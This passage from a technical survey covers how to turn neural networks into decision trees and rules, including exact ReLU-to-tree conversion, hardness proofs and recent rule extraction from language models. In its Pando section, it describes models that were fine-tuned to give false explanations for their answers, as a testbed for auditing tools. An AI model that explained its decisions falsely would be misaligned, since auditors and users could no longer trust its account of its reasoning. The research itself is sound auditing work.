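| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 196 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 127 |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 181 |
| Average of all ten | 87.9% | 78.3% | 33 | 178 |

In the third row, the rules must disagree with the network on at least 21.3% of pictures. In the first row, fidelity could be anywhere between 63% and 99.9%. The rules and the network have nearly the same accuracy there, but each is wrong on more than 18% of pictures, and they need not make the same mistakes.

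All these rules start from the last convolutional layer. When Townsend and colleagues extended the rules back through earlier layers, accuracy fell with each added layer and the number of conditions grew exponentially, much as it did for DeepRED.

NeSyFOLD also binarises the last layer of filters, but uses a learner called FOLD-SE-M, whose rules state a default and then list exceptions, such as "a room with a bed is a bedroom, unless it has a reception desk". In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2023) replace the layers that follow with these rules, so the combined model can classify images by itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that such a model becomes much harder for people to understand as the number of distinct conditions grows. To shorten the rules, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in the published version of *NeSyFOLD*, trained the network so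 that fewer filters are active, and report no loss of accuracy or fidelity. But this requires retraining the network, as tree regularization does.

### From neurons to named features

Feature-guided analysis starts with named features, such as pedestrians. Researchers mark which pictures contain a feature and fit a decision tree that predicts it from the network's neuron activations. Each path to a leaf where all the pictures have the feature, or all lack it, becomes a rule, for example "if neuron 15 is at most 0.68 and neuron 9 is at most 0.34, a pedestrian is present". The precision of a rule like this one is the share of pictures meeting its conditions that contain the feature. Its recall is the share of pictures containing the feature that meet its conditions.

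Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried to replicate the original results. The code was not public and one of the two data sets belonged to Boeing, so they rewrote the program and used other data. For each feature, they kept the rule that covered the most training images.

| Data | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport runways (original) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
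| Road scenes (original) | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| Handwritten digits (replication) | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma tissue (replication) | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

The replication's high precision is less impressive than it looks. For the digits, one of the two layers it analysed seems to contain the network's ten class scores, since the rules for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 all begin with the unit of the same number. The rule for 1 first requires unit 1 to exceed 4.34, so it shows little more than that the network is probably right when it is confident of a 1. Before building the trees, Formica and colleagues also removed the digits the network got wrong. For the tissue images, they kept only patches on which a network was more than 95% confident.

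Features that span several classes were harder to capture. The rule for "line", meaning any 1, 4 or 7, had a recall of only 28.7%. The rules for pairs of lymphoma types had recalls of 28.5% to 32.9%, about half of the 58% to 64% for single types, as one would expect if each rule mostly covers one type and misses the other instead of capturing what they share.

*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) raises recall by joining several rules with "or". In its example, 4,000 pictures contain a feature. One rule finds 2,900 of them with 31 false alarms, and another finds the remaining 1,100 with 221 false alarms. Together they find all 4,000, with a precision of 94.1%. In the tests, joining the ten best rules raised recall by 25.76% on the digits and 30.81% on the tissue images, while precision fell by less than 1%. If the other nine rules are about as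 long as the best one, the combined rule for a digit has over 200 conditions on unnamed neurons.

### What the tests mean

None of these methods explains how the network decides whether a test is true. The table shows what each one covers.

| Method | Network it describes | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Part-based tree (Zhang) | An altered and retrained network | The convolutional layers |
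| Neural-backed tree | A network whose final layer it replaces, normally after retraining | Every layer before the last |
| ProtoTree | None, since it is the classifier | The convolutional layers |
| ERIC | An existing network, unchanged | The layers up to the one it binarises |
| NeSyFOLD | A network whose later layers it replaces | The convolutional layers |
| Feature-guided analysis | An existing network, unchanged | The layers before the chosen neurons |

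A tree over the filters in the last convolutional layer leaves nearly all of the network unexplained. For ten classes, the final layer of ResNet18 has 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights, about 0.05%. In a standard VGG-16, the 13 convolutional layers perform about 99% of the multiplications. The tree is therefore only as clear as the names researchers give the filters, and the naming can easily go wrong.

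Zhang and colleagues named each filter in one bird network after the nearest of four landmarks (breast, forehead, nape and tail), so a filter for wings would also have received one of these names. They acknowledge that their penalty ties a filter to a part only roughly and that a filter may respond to the wrong thing in difficult pictures.

Townsend and colleagues named each filter by looking at the ten training pictures that activated it most. Some filters were easy to name, such as "crowd" for one that responded to busy streets. Another filter's top pictures included cars, a lake and planks of wood, and they called it "TreesMisc" because they had no better name. That name appears in the rule "grass, no tree trunks, no tree tops and no miscellaneous trees means a desert road". Even a name that fits the top ten pictures may not fit the rule, because a filter counts as "on" whenever its activation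 exceeds its average. The top ten may all show crowds while hundreds of other pictures that turn the filter on show none. ERIC's tests don't measure how often a filter is on without the thing it is named after.

Like hidden units, filters can represent a concept jointly or respond to several concepts each. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) describes a version of NeSyFOLD that first groups filters with similar feature maps. Grouping helps when several filters share a concept, but it can't separate two concepts within one filter.

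ProtoTree shows a picture instead of a word, so a reader can immediately spot some of the model's shortcuts. One prototype was a green leaf, which the tree used to distinguish a grey catbird from a black tern, because terns in the training pictures usually appear against sky or water. Another path used a patch of sky to recognise a nuthatch. Other prototypes are harder to interpret, since the patch doesn't show whether its colour or its shape matters, and Nauta and colleagues sometimes couldn't tell why the model found a picture similar to a prototype. Prototypes near the root were often the least clear, although every picture passes through them. The displayed rectangle can also be misleading, because each patch in a ResNet50's final feature map can depend on parts of the picture outside that rectangle.

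*NBDT* names its groups automatically with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. Each group gets the most specific term that covers all its classes, so a group of cats and dogs becomes "mammal". WordNet has no term for things found in water, such as fish and boats. In a less accurate network, one group contained frogs, cats and aeroplanes.

*NBDT* tests such names by taking pictures of classes the network never trained on and counting how many go down the branch that the name predicts. The share was 74.8% for "animal or vehicle" in a ten-class tree on ResNet18, 67.8% for "carnivore or hoofed animal", and 54.9% for "placental or vertebrate", a pair of names that overlap. In another test, 88% of seashore pictures went to a group of vehicles with blue surroundings, although the pictures contained no vehicles, so "blue background" would have been a more accurate name for that group.

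## Exact conversion of networks into trees and its limits

Trees over filters describe only the last layers of a network. A tree with oblique splits can represent the whole computation of a network built from rectifier units, giving the same output for every input. The tree's tests come directly from the weights, so it does not have to be fitted to samples.

### From units to leaves

A rectifier unit is either on, and outputs its total input, or off, and outputs zero. The activation pattern is the set of units that are on. Once we know the pattern, only additions and multiplications by constants remain, so the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The tree tests whether each unit is on in turn, and each leaf holds the formula for one pattern.

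Suppose a lending network has two hidden units and uses income *I* and debts *D*, both in tens of thousands:

*h*₁ = max(0, *I* − 2*D*)
*h*₂ = max(0, *I* − *D* − 3)
score = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1

The loan is approved if the score is positive. The tree first tests whether *I* − 2*D* is above zero, then whether *I* − *D* − 3 is above zero, and has four leaves.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Formula at the leaf | Example (income, debts) | Score |
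|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 | 20,000, 20,000 | −1, refuse |
| on | off | *I* − 2*D* − 1 | 30,000, 5,000 | 1, lend |
| off | on | *I* − *D* − 4 | 95,000, 50,000 | 0.5, lend |
| on | on | 2*I* − 3*D* − 4 | 50,000, 10,000 | 3, lend |

Three of the leaves need one more split, on the sign of their formula, to turn the score into a decision.

Deeper layers work the same way, except that a unit's test depends on the branch. Suppose a second-layer unit has the total 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1. Where only unit 1 is on, the test is whether 2*I* − 4*D* − 1 is positive. Where both units are on, the test is whether *I* − 3*D* + 2 is positive. On the other two branches the total is always negative, so only six of the eight possible on/off patterns can occur.

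A network with *M* rectifier units has at most 2^*M* activation patterns. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, notes that 64 units in the first layer already give 2⁶⁴ branches, which he calls intractable, though many of these branches may be impossible. With two inputs, each first-layer unit draws a line across the plane, and a line that crosses *k* earlier lines adds at most *k* + 1 regions, so 64 lines make at most 2,081 regions. With 64 inputs and one unit per input, however, all 2⁶⁴ patterns can occur. Convolutional layers make the bound much larger, because a filter counts as a separate unit at every position. The first layer of VGG-16 applies 64 filters at 224 by 224 positions, or about 3.2 million units.

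In his abstract, Aytekin extends the equivalence to any activation function. For a smooth one such as the sigmoid, his construction treats the curve as infinitely many straight pieces, so a single unit would need infinitely many branches. He concedes that this may not be useful and suggests using a few straight pieces, but then the tree only approximates the network. The tree also grows quickly, since ten units with five pieces each have almost 10 million patterns, compared with 1,024 for ten rectifiers.

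Other papers prove the result for particular kinds of network. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for every feedforward rectifier network and notes that finding and storing all the regions is still difficult. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) covers networks with one output unit. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) covers controllers that choose the action with the largest output. Its algorithm checks whether only one output can be the largest in a region, since the exact scores there then no longer matter.

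### Converting small networks

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, turned this idea into an algorithm, EC-DT. It goes through the units layer by layer, writes each leaf as a list of inequalities, and deletes any list whose inequalities contradict each other. Their example is a two-unit network for XOR, in which one of the four cases is impossible. This can happen if, for example, the units' totals are *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁, which can't both be positive. EC-DT takes its first split from the weights, so it doesn't have to search for one as the greedy learners that failed on XOR did.

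EC-DT was tested on networks with two hidden layers of five units. The table compares it with C5.0 trees extracted from the same networks. EC-DT's fidelity was 100% on every task. The sheepdog network steers a simulated dog that gathers stray sheep.

| Task | C5.0 fidelity | C5.0 rules | Conditions per rule | EC-DT rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin or not, from a pixel's colour | 91.9% | 48.3 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 11 |
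| Occupancy | 99.95% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 11 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 84.9% | 86.4 | 6.7 | 109.9 | 11 |
| Sheepdog | 94.2% | 791.3 | 5.0 | 232.0 | 9 |

The rule counts are far below the 2,048 combinations that ten hidden units and an output unit allow. But Nguyen and colleagues pruned the trees and measured fidelity on test data, or on random states for the sheepdog, so the counts may leave out regions that no data reached.

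On occupancy, exact conversion gains 0.05 points of fidelity but needs five times as many rules. On the sheepdog task it needs fewer rules than C5.0, because the network's boundaries are slanted. On both tasks, its conditions are much harder to read than C5.0's. A C5.0 rule for skin requires blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231. The EC-DT rule has 11 conditions like −0.47*B* + 1.51*G* + 0.04*R* > −5.23. The skin network has only 56 weights and biases, but writing out its 29 rules takes about 1,270 numbers.

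Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are less interpretable. They suggest drawing them instead, which works for three inputs but not for thirty. With red fixed at 255, for example, a rule becomes a polygon on a plot of blue against green.

They also built a hybrid, Extended C-Net, in which C5.0 learns rules from the last hidden layer and the network's weights are used to rewrite those rules in terms of the inputs. On the sheepdog task, its 137 rules had 99.45% fidelity to the network. In one group of states where the two disagreed, the rules sent the dog south when north was better, and the researchers partly blame such errors for the hybrid's worse herding.

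Aytekin's clearest example is a small network trained to compute *y* = *x*² for values of *x* between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 leaves, but many of the tests were redundant, such as checking whether *x* is below 0.32 when it is already known to be below −1.16. Removing the redundant tests left five leaves.

| Range of *x* | Output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67*x* − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00*x* − 0.12 |
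| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37*x* − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55*x* + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47*x* − 2.83 |

The tree lets a reader check the whole network. The network treats positive and negative inputs differently, although a number and its negative have the same square. It gives −0.12 for zero, and for 5, which is outside the training range, it gives 14.5 instead of 25. The tree is easy to read because the network has only one input, so every weighted sum reduces to a threshold on that input. The tree for Aytekin's second example, which has two inputs, already needed 39 numbers, compared with 15 in the network.

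### RENTT

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that avoids building most of the tree. It runs the training data through the network one layer at a time, records which activation patterns occur, and creates nodes only for those patterns. A data set of 1,000 applicants can therefore produce at most 1,000 leaves, however many units the network has.

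The shortcut makes the tree exact only in regions that contain training data. If no one in the training data falls in the same region as an applicant with an income of 95,000 and debts of 50,000, the lending tree lacks its third leaf and has no path for such an applicant. RENTT can add the branch, but it needs the original network's weights, so the network must stay in memory. The paper's method section describes building the branches from training data, while its discussion mentions training and testing data. If the test data also determined the branches, a perfect match on that data was guaranteed.

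Monke and colleagues timed RENTT and EC-DT on networks of increasing size for three small data sets (Iris, diabetes and car evaluation). EC-DT soon exceeded the capacity of their hardware. RENTT's running time grew roughly with the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, and its memory use with the power 1.7 to 1.9. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden units, they estimate that RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, compared with the 96 gigabytes in their workstation. A larger data set would probably need more, since its points would fall into more patterns. For EC-DT they extrapolate to around 10⁴⁹ years. This is probably too low, because they fitted a power law, while the full tree can double in size with each added unit.

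The paper calls the resulting trees "possibly too complex to understand", so it summarises each leaf by listing the weights in its formula and the product of each weight and its input's value. For the applicant with an income of 50,000 and debts of 10,000, the leaf's formula is 2*I* − 3*D* − 4, so income contributes 10, debts contribute −3, and the constant is −4. The reader gets a list of weights, as with the soft trees of Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, and doesn't see the branches.

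These weights describe the network exactly within the leaf's region. LIME's and SHAP's values differed from RENTT's by more than 150% on average on regression tasks with real data, and by far more on classification tasks. Monke and colleagues treat this gap as evidence that the other methods are wrong, but part of it comes from a different choice of baseline. For the function |*x*|, SHAP's values differed from RENTT's only by a constant of 0.5. On classification tasks, RENTT's weights also leave out the network's final activation function, so they may be on a different scale from explanations of a probability.

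### Does the tree make the network interpretable?

Converting a neural network into a decision tree usually does not make it interpretable, although the title of Aytekin's paper could suggest that it does. Trees are easy to follow when they are small and each test means something to the reader, and a converted tree usually meets neither condition. In the full conversion, a path has up to one test per hidden unit, and each test can be a weighted sum of all the inputs. For a network with 10,000 hidden units and 30 inputs, explaining one decision could take 10,000 tests with 30 weights each.

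The tests on a path also explain a decision poorly. The applicant with an income of 30,000 and debts of 5,000 gets a loan, and one test on the path is that income minus debts is at most 30,000. If income rises past 35,000, the test fails and the applicant moves to another leaf, but the score is 1.5 on both sides of the boundary and the answer is still "lend". A rectifier network's output has no jumps, so crossing from one region to the next changes the formula but rarely the decision. In an ordinary credit tree, neighbouring leaves often give different answers.

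Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, use the equivalence in the other direction, to represent trees as networks. They show that *M* units are enough for an oblique tree with 2^*M* leaves, and they present this compactness as an advantage of networks. Converting such a network into a tree expands the *M* units into 2^*M* leaves.

Exact conversion does have practical uses that don't require a developer to read the tree. The formulas match the network exactly, so they can support proofs about it. RENTT also counts the training inputs in each region, which can show where a network has had little data. Aytekin found regions in his second example that contained no training data.

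### A size limit for axis-aligned trees

Conversion may produce a larger tree than necessary, but some networks have no small equivalent tree with single-feature tests. For example, a single unit with 15 yes/no inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −7.5 is on when at least 8 of its inputs are on. Any tree that tests one input at a time and always matches this unit needs at least 12,870 leaves.

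To prove this, suppose two different inputs, *a* and *b*, each have exactly eight ones and reach the same leaf. They must then agree at every position tested on the path. Let *c* be a third input that has ones exactly where both *a* and *b* have them. It matches them wherever they agree, so it reaches the same leaf, which outputs "on". But *a* and *b* differ, so they share at most seven ones, and the correct output for *c* is "off". Each of the 6,435 inputs with exactly eight ones therefore needs its own leaf.

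The same argument works for inputs with exactly eight zeros if *c* has a one wherever *a* or *b* has one. Then *c* has at least eight ones, so the correct output is "on", but the leaf gives "off". These inputs therefore require another 6,435 leaves, all separate from the first 6,435 because their outputs differ. The total is 2 × 6,435 = 12,870.

This lower bound cannot be raised, because a tree that checks the inputs in order and stops at the eighth 1 or the eighth 0 has exactly 12,870 leaves. A single 8-of-15 test or a single oblique split computes the same function. With 31 inputs, the smallest axis-aligned tree has about 601 million leaves.

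Accepting imperfect fidelity helps less than one might hope. The table shows trees that take a majority vote over only the first few inputs, when all 32,768 input combinations are equally likely.

| Inputs the tree uses | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 60.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 66.1% |
| 7 | 70 | 75.0% |
| 11 | 924 | 83.9% |
| 13 | 3,432 | 89.5% |
| 15 | 12,870 | 100% |

Trees of another shape might do somewhat better. Real data can also be much easier for a tree to match. If the 15 inputs are symptoms that nearly always occur together, a tree that tests one of them will match the unit on almost every patient.

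### The difficulty of finding the smallest tree

Finding a small tree can be hard even when one exists. Golea published hardness results for rule extraction in 1996, and Koch, Strassle and Tan have worked since 2023 on learning small trees with queries.

The first concerns trees that must match a network on every input. Suppose a lender has a list of requirements, such as "a job, or savings, or no missed payment". A rectifier unit can check this one by computing max(0, *M* − *J* − *S*), where *M*, *J* and *S* are 1 for a missed payment, a job and savings respectively, and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 if the applicant violates the requirement and 0 if not. The network adds up one such unit per requirement and lends if the sum is below 0.5. Deciding whether any combination of answers meets every requirement is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. If none does, the smallest matching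 tree is a single leaf that refuses everyone. A fast method that always found the smallest tree would therefore solve satisfiability.

Allowing a larger tree than necessary doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose the lender also requires at least 8 of 15 further conditions, which adds one unit to the network. If nobody can meet the original list, one leaf is still enough, but if somebody can, the tree needs at least 12,870 leaves to determine whether that person meets the 8-of-15 requirement. A method guaranteed to find a tree within 10,000 times the smallest size would therefore distinguish the two cases. With more conditions, the same argument applies to any fixed factor.

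This argument fails if the tree may disagree with the network on a few inputs. For example, if only one combination of 40 yes/no answers meets every requirement, a tree that refuses everyone matches the network on all but one of about a trillion inputs.

Fidelity is usually measured on particular inputs, though, and finding the smallest tree that matches a network on a given set of applicants is also NP-hard. This holds even when the network has only one unit and the user can query it without limit. Suppose the unit refuses anyone with at least one warning sign, and that it refused six past applicants and approved six others, who had none.

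| Warning sign | Refused applicants who have it |
|---|---|
| No savings | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Missed payment | 1, 2, 5 |
| High debts | 3, 4, 6 |

An approved applicant has none of the signs. Along that person's path, the tree must test at least one sign of every refused applicant, or a refused applicant would end in the same leaf as the approved one. The smallest tree therefore tests the smallest set of signs that includes at least one from each refused applicant, here missed payments and high debts. Finding the smallest such set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Querying the unit doesn't help, because the user already knows exactly what it computes.

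A greedy learner would start with savings, which covers four refusals, and then need both of the other tests, so its tree would have three tests instead of two. For networks of this kind, always testing the sign that covers the most remaining refusals is guaranteed to take at most about 7.5 times as many tests as necessary when there are 1,000 refused applicants. The guarantee does not extend to networks in general, as XOR shows.

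Vidal and Ferry point out that many practical instances of NP-hard problems can still be solved. When an exact search can finish, it also shows how much larger the greedy tree is than the smallest one.

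## Language models and why small trees have not explained them

Most of the methods so far rely on a short list of named input features, a short list of possible outputs and a simple way to generate plausible inputs. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has none of these. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A tree could test whether the tenth token is "not", but the role of the tenth token changes from text to text, as the role of a single pixel changes from photograph to photograph.

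The outputs are just as hard to handle. Two summaries of the same article can be equally good and have very few sentences in common, so almost any copy of the model would have a fidelity close to zero if the replies had to match exactly. Generating queries is also a problem, because TREPAN draws each feature separately, and drawing each token separately would produce strings that nobody would write.

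Researchers have therefore narrowed the problem before extracting rules or trees. Some turn the language model into a classifier that answers yes or no, and others describe one component of the model at a time.

### Rules for a fine-tuned classifier

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, extracted rules from language models after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a single task. Their main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights and biases. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each of six yes/no tasks, such as detecting spam, toxic comments or sarcastic headlines. Two labels make fidelity easy to measure, and real texts from each data set take the place of artificial queries. Only the named features are still missing, and J-Miner gets those from the classifier's hidden activations:

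1. Run each text through the classifier and record the activations at every position of the text in the last ten layers.
2. Turn each set of activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the top three. The tool for this is the Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, which estimates which tokens the activations make more likely in the model's output.
3. Treat each surviving name as a yes/no variable. "Amazing" is on if it is among the top three at any position in any of these layers. Names that also appear in the prompt or the labels, such as "positive", don't count.
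4. Drop variables that are on in fewer than 3% of the texts, and rank the rest by how much more often they are on for one of the classifier's two outputs than for the other.
5. Keep the top 16 and fit a weighted sum of them to the classifier's outputs. Alternatively, fit a rule of at most five conditions joined by "and" and "or".

The ranking in step 4 has a simple justification. Suppose "click" is on in 70% of the messages that the classifier labels spam and in 10% of the others, a gap of 0.6. The rule "spam if click is on" then matches the classifier on 70% of one class and 90% of the other, averaging 80%, or ½ + ½ × 0.6. Gao and colleagues prove that no rule using this variable alone can do better when both classes count equally. Like a greedy tree learner, the ranking can miss the useful pair on a task such as XOR. On these six tasks, however, an exhaustive search over pairs reached an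 average fidelity of 82.1%, only slightly above the 81.1% for the two top-ranked variables.

The first column of the table gives the classifier's accuracy, and the other columns give fidelity on test data. The word rule is a weighted sum over 16 words that appear in the texts themselves. The researchers chose these words and fitted their weights in the same way.

| Task | Classifier accuracy | Always the commoner label | 16 words | 16 internal variables | Five conditions |
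|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0% | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Sentiment of short posts | 90.5% | 56.2% | 62.3% | 84.3% | 81.8% |
| Formal or informal | 94.8% | 51.5% | 78.7% | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 52.2% | 69.8% | 89.5% | 83.3% |
| Toxic comments | 85.5% | 57.2% | 61.0% | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 88.8% | 54.8% | 66.3% | 75.0% | 69.3% |

On average, a single internal variable reproduces 76.7% of the classifier's decisions and 16 reproduce 88.8%. The average baseline is 53.7%, so one variable closes half of the gap to a perfect copy and 16 close about three quarters. On sarcasm, the hardest task, 64 variables reproduced only 82.8% of the decisions.

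The names of the variables can mislead, just as the names of image filters can. In the post "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the activations at "soooo" turned on the variable "amazing", but the larger negative weights of the variables "bad" and "worse" outweighed it. Across the six tasks, the word that names a variable appeared in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the variable was on, so a reader can't check the rule against the text alone.

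Gao and colleagues also tested whether the classifier depends on the words where a variable was on. They deleted those words and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. It did in 61% of cases on average, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of random words. The words matter, but the rule only weakly predicts how the classifier responds to an altered text.

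The variables might also just restate a decision the classifier has already made, since they come from its later layers. This is less likely because, on the two sentiment tasks and on toxicity, rules that used only the earliest of the ten layers still matched 83% to 89% of the classifier's decisions. Reading the label directly from that layer, at the position where the classifier gives its answer, matched only 55% to 60%. The concern remains for a variable such as "bad", which is close to a decision by itself.

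### The classifier or the task

Rules can agree with an accurate classifier just by being accurate themselves, so the 281 test texts that the classifiers got wrong are the most informative. The J-Miner rules gave the same wrong label on 186 of these texts (66.2%), compared with about 90% agreement on the texts the classifiers got right. An auditor relying on those rules would therefore miss about a third of the classifiers' mistakes. The word rules gave the same wrong label on 143 of the 281 texts (50.9%).

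Gao and colleagues then kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the true labels. Average fidelity fell from 88.8% to 88.7%, and the refitted rules repeated 179 of the 281 mistakes. Learning the weights from the classifier instead of the true labels changed the number of repeated mistakes by seven, so the weights seem to describe the task about as well as they describe the classifier.

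The variables, however, come from the classifier's own activations, and the researchers used its outputs to choose which ones to keep. If a classifier mistakes a sarcastic review for praise, the "amazing" variable will probably be on, and any sensible set of weights will then give "positive". The classifier's peculiarities would be in the states of the variables, which the rule doesn't explain. One could test this by using one classifier's variables to predict another classifier's mistakes. If they predicted both classifiers' mistakes equally well, the mistakes would reflect difficult texts more than anything particular to one network.

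A further experiment gives more reason for caution about fidelity, because higher fidelity came with a less accurate account of what was happening inside the classifier. Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller network, with 33 million weights and biases, to predict the 16 variables from the text, and then applied the unchanged rule to its predictions. The result matched the classifier on 91.1% of texts, more than the rule achieved with the real variables. When the small network was also trained on the classifier's outputs, agreement rose to 93.3%, but the network's predictions of the variables became slightly worse. Both versions got all 16 variables right on fewer than one text in five.

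The results held up for other small models. Across four tasks and six models from four developers, fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3% and was always well above that of the word rules. Within one family, average fidelity fell from 89.9% at 0.8 billion parameters to 89.3% at 2 billion and 87.7% at 4 billion. The decline is small and based on only four tasks, so it doesn't show what would happen with a model a hundred times larger.

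### Trees planted in a language model

Nobody knows the true rule inside a spam classifier, so it is hard to tell whether an extracted rule is right. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Pando* by training language models to follow known rules. They fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, each to follow a randomly generated decision tree. Each input describes a case by ten named fields, such as the brand, colour and horsepower of a car, and the model answers yes or no. The trees are one to four tests deep, and a tree of depth *n* uses *n* fields. The researchers kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of validation inputs.

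Of the 720 models, a third also learned to give the true reasons for their answers, a third learned to give false reasons based on fields that the tree ignores, and the rest had no training in explanation. The second group matters for auditing because a language model's explanation of its answers can be fluent but wrong.

An AI agent then tried to work out each tree. GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's answers, in most conditions together with the output of one tool, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The tools included gradient attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if a field changed slightly, and relevance patching, a refinement of it. The logit lens turns hidden activations into scores for words, like the Jacobian lens but without its correction for the later layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites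 the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each intended to have one meaning. Circuit tracing follows the influence of such features through the layers.

The table gives the share of the 90 answers that the agent predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
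| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Tree search without an AI agent | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the models gave true explanations, reading those explanations worked best. When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools did not reliably help. Each figure is uncertain by about two points either way.

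The last row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. This method collects decision trees that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote among them, without using the model's internals. It did better than the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing in every column, and with false explanations it came within 0.2 points of the best tool. However, it has the advantage of assuming that the hidden rule is a tree, which an auditor of a real model couldn't do.

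All the methods got much worse as the trees got deeper. Without explanations, the agent with relevance patching scored 96.6% on trees of depth one and 60.8% on trees of depth four. Much of this drop follows from the number of queries. A tree of depth four has 16 leaves, and if the leaves are about equally likely, ten random inputs reach only seven or eight of them on average, so the agent has no example for the rest.

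Pando therefore measures how much the tools help when queries are scarce, and its results suggest that looking inside a network is, for now, a poor substitute for more queries. They aren't evidence against extraction by queries, because an ordinary tree learner would probably recover most of these trees if it had as many answers as TREPAN collects for a single split.

Zhong and colleagues investigated why most of the tools failed. For 80 of the car models, they calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether the tree used the field, after allowing for the field and its value. The share was 55.5% for relevance patching and 19.0% for gradient attribution, but only 2.3% for the logit lens and about 2% or less for the sparse autoencoders. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored. A high score for "colour" showed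 that the input mentioned a colour, which the agent could already read.

This seems to contradict J-Miner, where the same kinds of tool worked well. On four tasks, 16 variables from the logit lens matched 90.8% of the classifier's decisions and 16 from a sparse autoencoder matched 91.7%, compared with 89.9% for the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens gave more readable names, with 63 complete English words among its 64 variables, against 24 for the logit lens. But Gao and colleagues had the classifier's outputs on 1,194 to 2,400 texts for each binary task, enough to learn which variables go with which decision, while the agent in *Pando* had outputs on only ten inputs. Film reviews also have no named fields, so a tool that supplies some is useful, whereas the inputs in *Pando* already had them. Together, the two studies suggest that these tools are good at listing what a text contains but bad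 at identifying what a decision depends on.

Better use of the same tools may do little to change this. Zhong and colleagues let an AI research agent try 78 variants of the method over about 25 hours. The agent improved accuracy by only one or two points over relevance patching and found no new source of information inside the models.

### Rules for single attention heads

A more direct descendant of the weight-reading methods of the 1990s is the work of Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They described parts of GPT-2 small, which still produces ordinary text, instead of turning a model into a classifier. Its layers contain attention heads, units that gather information from earlier words. At each position, a head computes an average over the words so far:

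output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₜ*v*ₜ

The attention weights *a* add up to 1 and depend on both the current word and the earlier one. Each *v* is what an earlier word contributes. Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head and then tried to write a rule for when each feature is active.

The simplest form is the skip-gram rule, for example "a Canadian city followed later by 'speaks' makes 'English' more likely". Suppose that at "speaks" the head gives "Toronto" a weight of 0.8 and a value of 5, while the other words have a value of 0. The output is then 0.8 × 5 = 4. If the text also mentions Montreal, that word may get a weight of 0.75 and a value of −1. The weight of "Toronto" then falls to 0.2, and the output falls to 0.2 × 5 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.25. A rule that holds only if a certain word is absent, here "Montreal", is an absence rule. A third kind,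 the counting rule, depends on how often a word occurs.

People usually interpret a feature by looking at texts that activate it strongly, and those texts would never reveal the exception for Montreal. Friedman and colleagues found a real case in a feature that responds to the ends of web addresses but is weaker if the word "twitter" occurs earlier. They also tested such exceptions in the first layer by adding copies of the interfering word to the start of texts that activate a feature. The feature grew weaker as they added more copies. The paper gives the share of features in that layer affected by absence rules as over a quarter in one passage and over a third in another.

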